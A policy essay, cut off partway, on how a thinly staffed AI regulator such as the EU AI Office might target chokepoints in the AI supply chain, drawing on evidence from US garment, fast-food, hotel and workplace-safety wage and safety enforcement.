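# Where a regulator with few staff should apply pressure in the AI supply chain

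## The AI supply chain and the regulator with few staff

The AI supply chain is the network of organisations that develop and use AI products. It includes the makers of specialised chips, companies that rent out computing power, companies that train large models, software firms that build applications on those models, and the hospitals, banks and employers that use the applications. Most AI products involve several of these organisations, so a regulator that wants a product to be safe can approach many different firms. It will usually have far fewer officials than there are firms.

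In the European Union, for example, the European Commission's AI Office gained powers on 2 August 2026 to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can support many different applications. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates the most advanced models at 36 people. In November, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) described a network of about 9,700 organisations, or roughly 270 for each member of that unit.

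### Counting the officials

Published headcounts for the AI Office vary, mostly because they cover different groups of people. The European Commission's website lists more than 125 staff for the whole Office. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). The New York Times also put the safety unit at about 40 in September, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a total of 71 for the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit together. So about 40 people can examine an advanced model, and about 70 in total work on enforcing the Act.

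The Office is growing. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported 38 additional people to monitor AI companies. Politis described about 40 new posts across the two units during 2027, which may be the same expansion. Some outside groups think this is far too little. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter for 160 people by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026), an item on a Czech trade site. That figure appears to refer to the enforcement team, since the whole Office already has close to 160 people. Money is one obstacle. The Office had €46.5 million, while the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, started with £100 million, according to *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (Transformer, 2025).

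Officials also need a way to check what firms tell them. The AI Office sent model developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The signatories of a separate open letter argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify details such as computing use and test results for itself (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

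National authorities, which are responsible for most applications that one company builds on another company's model, are also behind schedule. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would act as their single point of contact, according to a European Parliament briefing reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

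Inspecting every firm in the AI supply chain once would take 36 officials roughly eighteen years. This assumes that two officials need four weeks to examine one firm properly and that all 36 do nothing else for 44 weeks a year, which would get them through about 200 firms a year. The network that Cen and colleagues describe includes 3,677 companies with an established tie to another company. The four weeks are a guess, but a round would still take nine years if each inspection took half as long, and more than four years if 160 officials worked at the slower pace. Developers replace their models several times in four years.

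The ratio is crude. Many of the 9,700 organisations are investors, universities or ministries, and many of the companies do no business in Europe. The count also misses organisations such as a hospital that buys AI software without a press release. Correcting either error would not change the regulator's position much. AI Founders, writing for Czech readers, concluded that enforcement will be selective and that a firm's main risk in the short term is that somebody complains about it.

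### One product, six layers

A program might condense a patient's old medical notes into a page that a doctor can read before an appointment. When the doctor selects a patient, the program sends the notes, with some instructions, to a large language model run by another company. That model runs on rented servers with specialised chips. It returns a summary, which the program displays for the doctor to correct or accept.

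A layer is all the firms that do the same job in this chain. Upstream means nearer to the chips and the models, and downstream means nearer to the patient. The table shows a typical arrangement, but individual contracts differ.

| Layer | Typical firms | What a firm here controls | What it can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | NVIDIA, AMD, TSMC | Who receives chips, and how many | Orders and shipments |
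| Compute providers, which rent out computing power | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud | Customers' accounts and capacity | Who the customer is and how much computing it uses; as a rule, not the notes |
| Model developers, which train general-purpose models and offer them to others | OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral | The model's behaviour, the terms of use, access to the model | Text that passes through its own service, so far as its contracts let it keep and read that text |
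| App builders | The company that sells the summarising program | The instructions to the model, the screens, the checks on the output | Summaries, doctors' corrections, complaints |
| App stores | Apple, Google | Whether the program appears in the store | The program's description, updates and reviews |
| Deployers, which use an AI system in their own work | The hospital | Whether to buy, who may use it, whether a doctor must check each summary | The patient, the full record and what happens next |

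The firms in this chain that can see a harm are seldom the ones that can change the most. Suppose a summary of a patient's record leaves out a penicillin allergy. The hospital is the most likely to notice, since it has the full record and the patient, but warning its doctors or canceling its contract won't protect other hospitals. The app builder can trace the fault and perhaps correct it for all its customers. The model developer could change how the model treats allergies in every medical program built on it, but it sees only the text it receives, so it can't detect the omission if the application never sent the page with the allergy on it. The compute provider could shut down the whole service but wouldn't know that anything had gone wrong.

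Real chains don't always follow the table. One company often works in several layers, and Google is in nearly all of them. A developer may also have no direct dealings with the firm that uses its model. For example, Cen and colleagues recorded ByteDance's use of OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without further consent. If the app builder uses one of those, the developer receives no text and has no access to withdraw, so it drops out of the chain. Doctors often use hospital software through a web browser, in which case the chain has no app store.

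### How the map came about, and where it leans

Cen and colleagues began with 36 organisations, chosen as major providers of large models. For every month since November 2022, their program searched Google for each name together with words such as "partnership", "investment" and "licensing", and saved the resulting news articles, press releases and company blogs. A language model then read each page twice and extracted pairs of organisations, labelling the kind of tie between them. The search produced over 13,000 documents. Merging duplicate names left 9,700 organisations, and dropping those with fewer than three entries left 4,520. The researchers checked 50 of the extracted ties by hand. Forty-five were right in every field, four had sources that nobody could check, and one had the wrong status. The ties on the map therefore seem fairly reliable, and the larger worry is what the map leaves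 out.

Google has the most recorded ties (1,345), followed by NVIDIA (1,163), Microsoft (1,031), OpenAI (981), Anthropic (771) and Amazon (522). But OpenAI ranks first when ties to important organisations count for more, and NVIDIA ranks first by the number of organisations within two steps downstream (1,817).

The figures on concentration matter more to a regulator than the ranking. The best-connected tenth of companies hold about 80% of the recorded ties between companies. Cen and colleagues also computed the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares of all the firms. Its inverse is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration. That number is about 18 for chips and computing, out of 740 companies, and about 28 for models, out of 1,204. Thirty-six officials could follow a few dozen firms but not thousands.

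These results should be discounted somewhat because the search began with model developers. All fifteen of the best-connected organisations were among the 36 starting names, for which the program had searched every month. TSMC, which manufactures chips for NVIDIA and others, was not a starting name and has far fewer recorded ties, yet it comes out furthest upstream when the researchers rank organisations by who supplies whom. The searches were also in English, from a location in San Francisco, and could not pick up confidential contracts. On the other hand, the index may understate concentration because it counts ties, not their value. Cen and colleagues think that weighting firms by revenue would probably show more concentration. The map is a good guide to which upstream firms deserve a closer look, but a regulator would have to find out from the firms themselves how many app builders and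 hospitals depend on each of them.

### The fissured workplace

Labour inspectorates have been short of staff for much longer. The best-known account of their problem is *The Fissured Workplace* (2014) by David Weil, an American economist who ran the Wage and Hour Division of the US Department of Labor from 2014 to 2017. It describes how large companies stopped employing many of the people who do their work but kept control of the work through contracts. A hotel may carry a famous name while an investor owns the building, a management company runs it and a staffing agency employs the cleaners. The brand does not pay the cleaners, but its standards still define what counts as a clean room.

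The agencies compete for such contracts largely on price, so their margins are thin. Wages are the main cost they can cut, so unpaid overtime and illegally low pay are concentrated among small firms at the bottom. An inspector who visits one agency may recover some back pay, but the brand's terms don't change, and the next agency is under the same pressure to cut costs.

Weil advised directing pressure at lead firms, such as clothing brands and franchisors, whose terms many other firms must meet to stay in business. The firms that rely on a lead firm, called dependent firms, may sell to it, as a sewing contractor does, or buy from it, as a franchisee does. Inspectors also hope for general deterrence, which is better compliance among firms they haven't visited because they have visited others. A small inspectorate visits so few employers that it depends on either lead firms' influence over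 dependent firms or general deterrence.

AI matches Weil's description only in part. Model developers never employed the people who now write medical software, so they have shed no jobs. It also isn't clear that app builders have thin margins, since some have plenty of investors' money. But AI does have the same split between the firm that sets the terms and the firm that answers for the result. Cen and colleagues cite Widder and Nafus, who interviewed engineers and found that people working on one component of an AI system tended to accept responsibility only for that component. A small app builder in a hurry also has much the same reason to skip testing as a cleaning agency has to skip overtime pay.

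### Five tests for a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a place in the chain where a few firms control something that many others need. Whether it is any use to a regulator depends on more than size. Five tests, each with one plain question, cover most of what matters:

- Coverage: how much of the activity passes through how few firms?
- Control: what can the firm make others do?
- Visibility: what can the firm see of what others do?
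- Exposure: what can the regulator make the firm lose if it does nothing?
- Substitutes: how easily can others get round the firm?

A firm that does very well on one test may be no use to the regulator if it fails another. NVIDIA scores highly on coverage, and its customers have few alternatives, but it knows nothing about the summaries its chips help to produce and could do little about an allergy missing from one. An app builder sees a good deal and can correct the fault, but it covers only its own customers, and there are a great many app builders. The four remaining candidates are more promising: model developers, compute providers, app stores and large deployers.

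### Pressing suppliers and pressing customers

One difference between clothing and AI affects how far the labour evidence carries over. When US wage inspectors put pressure on clothing brands, the brands pressed the workshops that supplied them. A brand can do this because it pays the workshops and can move an order to another one with little effect on its own sales.

A model developer would have to put pressure on its own customers. Each app builder it turns away is lost income and possibly a new customer for a rival. That makes the developer more like a franchisor, such as a fast-food chain that collects fees from its franchisees but still inspects their kitchens. The chain inspects them because one dirty restaurant damages the reputation of the others. It also has a strong hold on its franchisees, who have often put their savings into a restaurant under its brand.

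The developer's position is weaker on both counts. Patients seldom know whose model wrote a summary, so a bad one harms the developer's reputation less. An app builder can often move to another model by rewriting part of its software. If the regulator presses a single developer, the customers with the most to hide may switch to a competitor. Pressing the main rivals at the same time would prevent most of this switching, though open-weight models would remain an option.

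Of the four candidates, only large deployers buy from the firms they would have to police, as clothing brands do. A hospital group can refuse to buy notes software that lacks certain checks, so the app builders have to add them or lose the sale. Compute providers sell to the firms they would have to police, and app stores take a commission from theirs. The evidence from the garment industry therefore applies most directly to large deployers, while franchising is the closer precedent for the other three.

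## Moving pressure from workshops to their customers: the US garment programme

In the second half of the 1990s, the US Department of Labor's Wage and Hour Division, which enforces the federal minimum wage and overtime pay, began to press the companies that placed orders with sewing workshops. For decades it had inspected the workshops themselves. It also sent investigators to randomly chosen workshops in Southern California and New York, twice in each place, so there are figures on what followed.

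A "manufacturer" in this industry often designs and cuts the garments, sells them to retailers and pays contractors to do the sewing. The manufacturer is the lead firm and the contractor is the dependent firm. A typical contractor in women's clothing has 25 to 35 workers, and the owner often used to sew for a living. Contractors offer much the same service, so they face the same pressure on price as the agencies that supply hotel cleaners.

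### Why inspecting the workshops failed

Weil (2010), in *Improving Workplace Conditions through Strategic Enforcement*, a report to the Division, reported that the Division made about 800 inspections a year among roughly 10,000 workshops between 1996 and 2000, so a contractor's chance of a visit in any one year was about 8%. The typical civil penalty was $1,086, while a contractor with 35 workers underpaid them by about $11,850 a year.

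The expected penalty was therefore 0.08 × $1,086, or about $87 a year. An investigator would also make the contractor hand over back pay. If p is the chance of an inspection, B the amount underpaid in a year and F the penalty, a year of underpayment saves the contractor B and costs it p × (B + F) on average, assuming the investigator recovers one year's back pay. Underpaying is profitable whenever that cost is less than B. Here the cost was about $1,035, less than a tenth of the $11,850 saved.

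A penalty of F = B × (1 − p) / p would exactly cancel the gain, where B is the gain and p is the inspection rate. At an inspection rate of 0.08, that penalty is about $136,000, or 125 times the typical penalty of $1,086. If the penalty had stayed at $1,086, the Division would have had to inspect 92% of the workshops every year to cancel the gain.

This calculation is simplified. Investigators often check two years of records, and recovering both years' pay would raise the expected cost to about $2,000, still only a sixth of one year's gain. On the other hand, a first-time violator owes back pay but no penalty (Weil 2006, *Lean Retailing and Supply Chain Restructuring*), so a contractor caught once loses only money it already owed. The full calculation in *Public Enforcement/Private Monitoring* (Weil 2005) allows for a higher chance of inspection and for penalties after a first offence, and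 cheating still paid.

Many contractors in Los Angeles behaved as the calculation predicts. Of 35 workshops that the Division had caught breaking the law in 1998 or 1999, 22 were still breaking it when investigators checked again, according to Apparel News' *California* (2000). The Division charged 17 contractors a total of more than $270,000 for repeated violations, or about $16,000 each, which is less than an eighth of the $136,000. Compliance was better in San Francisco and Oakland, where 86% of the contractors with earlier violations were obeying the law by 1999, according to the US Department of Labor's *Most Bay Area Garment Shops Pay Required Wages* (1999). But that market had only about 400 workshops, and the Division had surveyed it three times since 1995.

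The problem extends beyond clothing. Stansbury (2021), in *Do US Firms Have an Incentive to Comply with the FLSA*, concluded that federal penalties and enforcement still give many American firms too little reason to pay legal wages.

An AI regulator would face similar odds. If it examined 200 of the 3,677 connected companies on Cen and colleagues' map each year, each company would have about a 5.4% chance of being examined in a given year. The regulator would usually have no back pay to recover, so to deter violations, its fine would have to be about 18 times what the company saved by skipping its tests. The EU's AI Act allows fines in the millions of euros, so the law could permit a fine of that size, but officials might not impose it on a small app builder for a first offence.

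### Blocking the shipment

The Division already had a stronger power, which it had long ignored. Section 15(a) of the Fair Labor Standards Act, the 1938 law that sets the federal minimum wage, bans the interstate shipment of goods made in violation of the Act, which officials call "hot goods". The US Department of Labor can ask a court to stop the shipments, and the order can apply to anyone who holds the goods as well as to the employer who made them, according to the department's *Fact Sheet #80* (2014).

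This had mattered little while retailers kept large stocks and expected long delays. In the 1990s the big chains cut their stocks and began to reorder weekly. In the 2006 paper Weil describes a typical order for men's jeans. The retailer's computer sends it on Sunday evening, once the weekend's sales are known. The jeans must reach the retailer's distribution centre by Wednesday, and they are on the shop's tables by Thursday morning. A manufacturer that misses the date may face a penalty, a cancelled order or the loss of the retailer's business. Holding up its garments could therefore cost it far more than the workshop owed in wages.

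From 1996 the Division used this threat to recruit manufacturers. The procedure went roughly as follows:

1. Investigators find unpaid wages at a contractor and identify the manufacturers whose garments it is sewing.
2. The Division blocks the shipment of those garments, or threatens to.
3. To get them released, the manufacturer makes sure that the workers receive their back pay and signs a monitoring agreement. This is a contract with the Department in which it undertakes to check its contractors and correct violations.
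4. The manufacturer signs a second contract with each of its contractors. It sets out the wage rules, the records the contractor must keep and the way to convert piece rates into hourly pay, which had often been in dispute.
5. The manufacturer, or a firm it hires, visits each contractor without notice at least once every 90 days. The visitors read payrolls and time cards, count finished pieces and interview workers in private. If they find underpayment, the manufacturer stops shipping the affected goods until the workers have their money.

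These are the terms of the Department's model agreement. Manufacturers signed voluntarily in the sense that they could have fought the embargo instead. They negotiated the details, so actual terms varied.

In a New York sweep in March 1997, investigators found violations worth $6,500 at a contractor called L&M, and the US Department of Labor stopped two manufacturers, Why Not and Carol Wren, from shipping the garments. The Department reported that Carol Wren then signed a monitoring agreement, so one inspection led to monitoring of Carol Wren's other contractors too. The benefit could also spread to other manufacturers' orders, because many workshops sewed for several customers at once. In Southern California in 1998, 69% of workshops had worked for two or more manufacturers in the previous six months.

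The Department did not have to show that the manufacturer had underpaid anybody, because the violation attached to the garments. The delay also hurt the manufacturer at once, whereas a fine might arrive years later, after appeals. AI software has no shipment to hold in a warehouse, so the nearest equivalent would be an order suspending sales of a product or access to a model. A regulator would need a legal ground for that order that does not depend on showing that the lead firm itself broke the rules.

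### Results in the random surveys

The Division surveyed garment contractors in Southern California in 1998 and 2000 and in New York in 1999 and 2001. It picked them at random from the states' registration lists for clothing firms and fully investigated each one, conducting interviews and usually reviewing two years of records. The lists leave out unregistered workshops, where conditions may well have been worse.

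Weil's team sorted the contractors by how closely their customers checked them, based on seven activities such as reading time cards or recommending corrections. "Any monitoring" meant at least one customer did at least one of the seven. "Comprehensive monitoring" meant payroll review plus unannounced visits. A California contractor counted as comprehensively monitored only if every current customer did both, while in New York one customer was enough. The table gives minimum-wage violations per 100 workers, then the share of contractors with none.

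| Survey | Contractors analysed | No monitoring | Any monitoring | Comprehensive monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern California 1998 | 71 | 52 (33%) | 27 (54%) | 22 (65%) |
| Southern California 2000 | 62 | 44 (11%) | 23 (57%) | 9 (74%) |
| New York 1999 | 79 | 31 (54%) | 17 (73%) | 3 (84%) |
| New York 2001 | 67 | 14 (78%) | 7 (92%) | 4 (96%) |

The pattern is the same in all four surveys. In the 1999 survey of 57 firms in the San Francisco area, for example, 57% of unmonitored contractors complied with federal wage law, compared with 76% of those with some monitoring and 90% of those whose customers carried out at least six of the checks.

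Raw comparisons like these may mislead, because larger or better-run workshops may attract more monitoring and also pay better. Weil's team therefore ran regressions that controlled for each contractor's size, main product, years in business, number of customers and ability to charge more for faster delivery. The estimated effect of monitoring of any kind then ranged from 4 to 11 fewer violations per 100 workers, but it was not statistically significant in any survey.

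Payroll review combined with unannounced visits did better. It was associated with a further reduction of 20 violations per 100 workers in both California in 2000 and New York in 1999, and both results were significant at the 5% level. The estimated reductions of 8 in California in 1998 and 12 in New York in 2001 were not significant. Weil's description of the California effects as consistently large and significant holds for back pay owed per worker, though in 1998 only at the 10% level. For the number of violations, it holds only in 2000.

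The samples were small. The fall from 44 violations to 9 in California in 2000 comes from comparing about 18 contractors with no monitoring to about 19 with comprehensive monitoring. The standard error on the regression estimate implies that the further reduction of 20 could be anywhere from about 4 to about 36.

Still, it is useful to know that weak monitoring produced weak results. About 70% of Los Angeles workshops counted as monitored in 2000 because somebody had carried out at least one of the seven checks. Gerald Hall, who ran the programme as a deputy administrator at the Division, said in the Los Angeles Business Journal's *Labor Officials Turn to Courts to Stem Violations* that a single check was not monitoring at all. If the same is true of AI, a regulator should give little credit to a developer that merely asks its customers to accept a code of conduct.

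### Changed conduct or better matches

The Division did not choose at random which manufacturers signed agreements, and manufacturers chose their own contractors. A manufacturer that feared another embargo had good reason to replace careless workshops with careful ones. If nothing else changed, this sorting would have left the careful workshops with the monitored manufacturers and the careless ones with everybody else, and no worker would have been better paid. The surveys did not follow the same workshops over time, so they cannot provide direct evidence of sorting.

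Weil made two checks, both on the California data for 2000. One looked only at contractors that the Division had already caught breaking the law. Government publications named these contractors, so careful manufacturers presumably avoided them, and any link between monitoring and good conduct within this group would probably come from monitoring itself. The link was strong, with 26.7 fewer violations per 100 workers under comprehensive monitoring. The check's weakness is that manufacturers might have hired only those past offenders that had visibly reformed.

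The other check separated new contractors from established ones. A workshop less than two years old has no track record, so manufacturers can hardly select it for good behaviour. Among these new contractors, comprehensive monitoring was associated with 22.3 fewer violations per 100 workers. Weil found no statistical link among the older ones and took this as strong evidence of sorting. That reading is hard to follow, because sorting should create a link among older contractors, with the careful ones working for the monitored manufacturers. It seems at least as likely that monitoring did little for established workshops, or that the sample of 34 was too small to show an effect.

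So the evidence that conduct really changed is reasonable but not strong, and it rests mainly on new workshops in one region in one year. In their journal article, *Regulating Labour Standards via Supply Chains*, Weil and Mallo (2007) wrote that the initiatives were "associated with" substantial reductions in violations, and the data support little more than that.

The surveys give a rough ceiling for pass-through, the share of a lead firm's dependent firms that change their conduct after a regulator presses the lead firm. Pass-through would equal the gap in compliance between comprehensively monitored and unmonitored contractors if sorting and other differences between workshops played no part. That gap was 18 percentage points in New York in 2001, around 30 in New York in 1999 and California in 1998, and 63 in California in 2000. True pass-through is probably lower, and these figures apply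 only to comprehensive monitoring, which covered at most 37% of the contractors in any survey.

Sorting can still help a regulator. If enough manufacturers insist on careful contractors, careless ones run short of customers and new ones have a reason to comply from the start. Weil thinks this happened in New York, where violations among contractors less than two years old fell from 26.5 per 100 workers in 1999 to 4.5 in 2001, while the rate among older contractors barely changed. Across the New York market, the share of contractors obeying the minimum wage rose from 65% to 87%.

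Monitoring can't have produced all of that gain directly. Between the two New York surveys, compliance among contractors with no monitoring rose from 54% to 78%, as much as in the market as a whole. New workshops may have been complying in the hope of winning customers that monitored their contractors, as Weil's account suggests. But the economy was strong for most of the period and the federal minimum wage did not change, so ordinary pay may have risen above the legal minimum at more workshops. Without a comparable city that had no programme, it is impossible to tell how much of the gain the programme caused.

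There was no similar improvement in Southern California. The proportion of contractors obeying the minimum wage fell from 49% to 44%, and violations per 100 workers fell from 32 to 29.5. Both changes are well within the range of chance, so Weil is generous to count the second as an improvement across the market. Weil suggests two explanations for the difference from New York. The more persuasive is that New York manufacturers typically used fewer contractors, so each had more reason to find ones that obeyed the law. The other is that the New York programme started earlier, in 1996 rather than 1998, but according to the Los Angeles Business Journal, voluntary monitoring in Los Angeles was already six years old in 2000.

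Officials in Los Angeles were disappointed at the time. Only a third of contractors complied with all the federal wage rules in 2000, down from 39% in 1998. Hall admitted to the Los Angeles Business Journal that the Division had been "overly optimistic" about monitoring, and blamed manufacturers for ignoring their monitors' advice. The manufacturers hired and paid the monitors, who did not have to report their findings to the government.

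### Southern California after 2000

Later surveys found no lasting gain in Southern California. In 2016 the Division investigated 77 randomly chosen contractors and found violations at 85% of them, as Apparel News' *Department of Labor Blasts So Cal Factories for Wage Theft* reported. Those contractors owed 865 workers $1.3 million. In 2022 investigators visited 50 randomly chosen contractors and found violations at 80% of them, according to the US Department of Labor's *2022 Southern California Garment Worker Survey*. One contractor paid as little as $1.58 an hour.

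These percentages cover any breach of the federal wage law, including overtime and record-keeping, so they aren't comparable with Weil's minimum-wage figures. On the same measure, the figures were 61% in 1998 and about 67% in 2000. The samples are so small that the 2022 result, taken alone, could differ from the 2000 result by chance, though the 2016 result probably reflects a real difference. Either way, compliance had not improved in two decades.

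Ilse Metchek, who led the California Fashion Association, a trade group, objected that the 2016 study was flawed because the Division had historically targeted badly run factories. The objection applies more strongly to the Division's ordinary inspections. It found violations in 94% of 129 such inspections in 2017, which it did not present as a random sample, according to the US Department of Labor's *U.S. Department of Labor Recovered $1.6 Million in Back Wages and Damages*. A regulator needs random inspections to know whether its programme works, and the Division deserves credit for carrying them out.

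The Division kept using the programme, so abandonment does not explain its failure. In 2018 the US Department of Labor obtained a court order against RK Apparel, a Los Angeles manufacturer that had promised not to ship hot goods and then sent a batch to the retailer Charlotte Russe. The department was still using the power six years later, and its top lawyer warned companies to monitor their supply chains closely (US Department of Labor, 2024). The Division carried out 221 investigations in the region's industry in the 2014 fiscal year, according to the US Department of Labor's *Workers face millions in unpaid wages in Southern California garment industry*. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California is hotbed for wage theft in garment industry* (2014) put the number of garment businesses in Los Angeles at 2,174. A business's yearly chance of being investigated was therefore about 0.10, slightly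 higher than the 0.08 of the late 1990s.

Weak follow-up is one likely cause. By Hall's account, the Division had one or two investigators out on a given day to cover 5,000 Los Angeles shops, and it won fewer than a handful of hot goods judgments in its record year. Edna Bonacich, who co-wrote a book on the industry, thought firms had learned that the Department would not follow up. A manufacturer that has signed an agreement and expects no second embargo has little reason to keep paying for visits. Most firms settle to get their goods moving, so the threat of an embargo can work without many court cases, but only if firms believe it.

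Another likely cause is that manufacturers pay too little for sewing. In the 2022 survey, the Division timed the work on garments and compared its cost with what manufacturers paid. On average, the fee was $2.75 per garment too low for the contractor to pay legal wages, according to the US Department of Labor's *Unfit wages* (2023). Manufacturers were signing monitoring agreements in the same year. A contractor paid that little can lose the order, lose money, or underpay workers and hide it. Many evidently hid it, as 36% of the contractors surveyed had falsified their time and pay records and another 28% kept none. Payroll review, one of the two measures that had worked in combination in 2000, is of little use when the payroll is false.

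*Buyer Power, Pricing Practices, and Labor Outcomes in Global Supply Chains* (Anner, Bair and Blasi, 2012) argues that low prices are the root of the problem and that monitoring does not address them. It points to the older American "jobbers agreements", which the International Ladies Garment Workers' Union negotiated with lead firms in the twentieth century. These made the lead firm pay contractors a fair price, limited its freedom to switch between them and made it directly liable for some labour costs. The paper credits the agreements with dramatically improving wages and conditions. The Division's monitoring agreements made manufacturers responsible for back pay, but the model terms that Weil lists do not cover price.

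Esbenshade (2018), in *A Review of Private Regulation*, drew the related conclusion from a decade of research on the global industry that neither codes of conduct nor monitoring could replace state enforcement or workers' own organisations. Company codes seldom have an embargo behind them, so this is weaker evidence against the American programme than it may appear. But it fits what happened in Los Angeles, where monitoring lost much of its value once the threat behind it faded.

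In the AI supply chain, the price problem applies most directly to large deployers, because they are the buyers. Suppose a hospital group requires its suppliers to test notes software for missing allergies, then gives the contract to the lowest bidder. If that price doesn't cover the cost of testing, the supplier has a reason to invent test results, just as a sewing contractor in the same position has a reason to invent time cards. A regulator that presses the hospital group would have to examine the price it pays for the software as well as the testing it requires.

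## Estimating how far deterrence will spread

Wage compliance among New York's sewing workshops improved even where no customer monitored them, but without a comparison city nobody could tell how much of the improvement came from the programme. Studies of other industries come closer to isolating such effects. Some measure how inspecting a firm affects its competitors, while others measure how a lead firm's demands affect its dependent firms or how an audit affects the audited firm's suppliers. An AI regulator needs a rough estimate of each effect, because 36 officials could examine only about 200 firms a year themselves.

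### Restaurants in the same zip code

Weil looked for an effect on competitors in American fast food. Between 2001 and 2005, the Wage and Hour Division carried out about 1,900 investigations at outlets of the 20 largest chains, which had more than 100,000 outlets in total. About 40% of the outlets it visited were breaking federal wage law. For each outlet visited, Weil counted how many other top-20 outlets in the same five-digit zip code (a small postal area) the Division had investigated in the previous year. He counted directed investigations, which the Division plans itself, separately from those that follow a worker's complaint.

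| Investigations nearby in the previous year | Outlets in violation, by number of directed investigations | Outlets in violation, by number of complaint investigations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 38% |
| 1 | 26% | 43% |
| 2 | 18% | 61% |
| 3 or more | 11% | 65% |

The last row is based on 57 outlets for directed investigations and 20 for complaints. The complaint column probably rises because workers complain most in areas where employers often underpay. Raw comparisons can therefore overstate or understate deterrence.

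Weil then controlled for each outlet's size, brand and ownership, the number of rival outlets, and the area's population and location. Each additional investigation of another brand in the same zip code was associated with an outlet owing $886 less in back pay, compared with an average of $1,350. When Weil separated directed from complaint investigations, each additional directed investigation was associated with $1,466 less (standard error $458). Complaint investigations had no statistically significant effect on any measure. The size of their estimated effect on back pay is unclear, because Weil's table gives $2.55 but the text describes it as about three-quarters of the directed effect.

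The dollar amounts are too large to take literally, because the directed effect is bigger than the average amount owed. Weil also puts the fall in the probability of a violation at 56%, which can't mean percentage points when only 40% of outlets were in violation. The published figures are probably raw coefficients from a tobit model, which Weil used because it suits outcomes that are often zero. These coefficients overstate the change in the average. If that is the reason, the change in actual dollars would be roughly 40% as large, or about $350 for an investigation of either kind and $590 for a directed one. The directed estimate also comes from a model with looser controls for location, which Weil notes tend to produce larger effects.

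A more serious limit is that the data cover only outlets that the Division investigated. Suppose it runs a campaign in one town for two years. Most of the second year's visits will also be directed, and directed investigations find fewer violations than complaint investigations because nobody has reported a problem. The town would seem to have improved even if no restaurant had changed its conduct. Weil's list of controls does not include what prompted the later visit.

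The effect was also very local. When Weil widened the area to a three-digit zip code, one more investigation was associated with only $75 less back pay, a difference that could be due to chance. A result of about this size would be expected if the whole effect stayed in the original neighbourhood. The chains had outlets in 14,481 five-digit areas, and the United States has roughly 900 three-digit areas, so each three-digit area contains about 16 of the five-digit ones. A reduction of $886 in one of those 16 averages about $55 across all of them.

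Weil offers several possible explanations for the strong local reaction. Investigations were rare enough for local owners to notice them, with only about 17% of the five-digit areas having one in five years. Owners also meet through franchise associations and chambers of commerce, and workers may carry the news with them when they change jobs. The Division also publicised its directed campaigns with press releases, letters to employers and often a summary of the results, whereas a complaint stayed between the Division and the employer. If an AI regulator works mainly from complaints, each one may get a product fixed, but other app builders will learn nothing from it unless the regulator tells them.

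### Hotels and the firms they watch

The same test on hotels suggests that news of an investigation spreads only among firms that watch one another. For independent hotels, Weil found that one more investigation of another independent nearby was associated with $702 less back pay (standard error $175). An investigation of a branded hotel was associated with $211 more back pay at independents, and an investigation of an independent with $209 less at branded hotels, but neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

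Weil concluded that branded hotels follow the market leaders. Investigating one of the top five brands was associated with $474 less back pay at other branded hotels, by far the largest estimate for the branded group. But the standard error was $348, so the true effect could easily be zero. The evidence that deterrence spreads among independent hotels is much stronger. Weil thinks a trade association that represents more than half of independent owners may have spread news of investigations among them.

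Location matters little to competition between app builders, so their equivalent of a neighbourhood is probably a line of business. A company that sells software for summarising medical notes has reason to follow cases against the direct rivals it meets at trade fairs and in hospital tenders, but it may pay little attention to a case about hiring software. The hotel results also cast some doubt on whether fining a famous company deters everyone. A builder with 20 employees may not see a case against Google as relevant to it.

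### Press releases as an enforcement tool

The best evidence on publicity comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began, without announcing the policy, to issue press releases about facilities it had penalised $40,000 or more. A facility penalised $39,000 is much like one penalised $41,000, but OSHA was far more likely to issue a press release about the second. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) uses this cut-off to compare what happened afterwards at other nearby facilities in the same industry.

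Those facilities committed fewer violations and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to match the improvement from one press release. In slides, Johnson (2022) reported that the effect extended to 50 kilometres, and that other facilities in that radius improved about 75% as much as if OSHA had inspected each of them. A summary from Duke University, where Johnson works, described the improvement as larger than direct inspections would have produced, but Johnson's slides are the safer guide.

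This effect reaches much further than the one in fast food, perhaps because a newspaper covers a wider area than restaurant owners' gossip. Johnson's design is also stronger, since small differences in penalty determine which side of the cut-off a facility falls on. But it shares one of the fast-food study's limits, because OSHA records violations only where it inspects. The result applies most directly to cases with penalties near $40,000. Larger scandals might have a stronger effect or, if other employers consider them exceptional, a weaker one.

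Johnson's evidence suggests that employers acted to avoid costly reactions from their workers. The effect was larger in areas with robust local newspapers, which were more likely than national ones to cover the press releases, and much larger where unions were strong. Publicity therefore worked best where people saw the news and could penalize the employer.

For medical software, that reader is more likely to be a hospital's purchasing department than the software company's staff. A press release that names the product, describes the fault and explains how to check for it would give hospitals something to ask every supplier about. Software for small businesses may have no such reader. The regulator also has to finish a case before it can publicize it, so publicity can extend the effect of inspections but can't replace them.

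Even if publishing a case had only a tenth of the effect Johnson found, it would do as much as 21 inspections. Ten such cases would match what 36 officials could do in a year of visiting firms.

### How news of a fine travels

Brazilian data cover uninspected firms as well as inspected ones. Since 1991 Brazil has required companies with more than 100 workers to fill 2% to 5% of their jobs, depending on company size, with people with disabilities. The government barely enforced the rule until 2012, when it gave inspectors clearer procedures and the number of fines rose sharply. In 2018 the fine was about $600 for each job a firm fell short of its quota.

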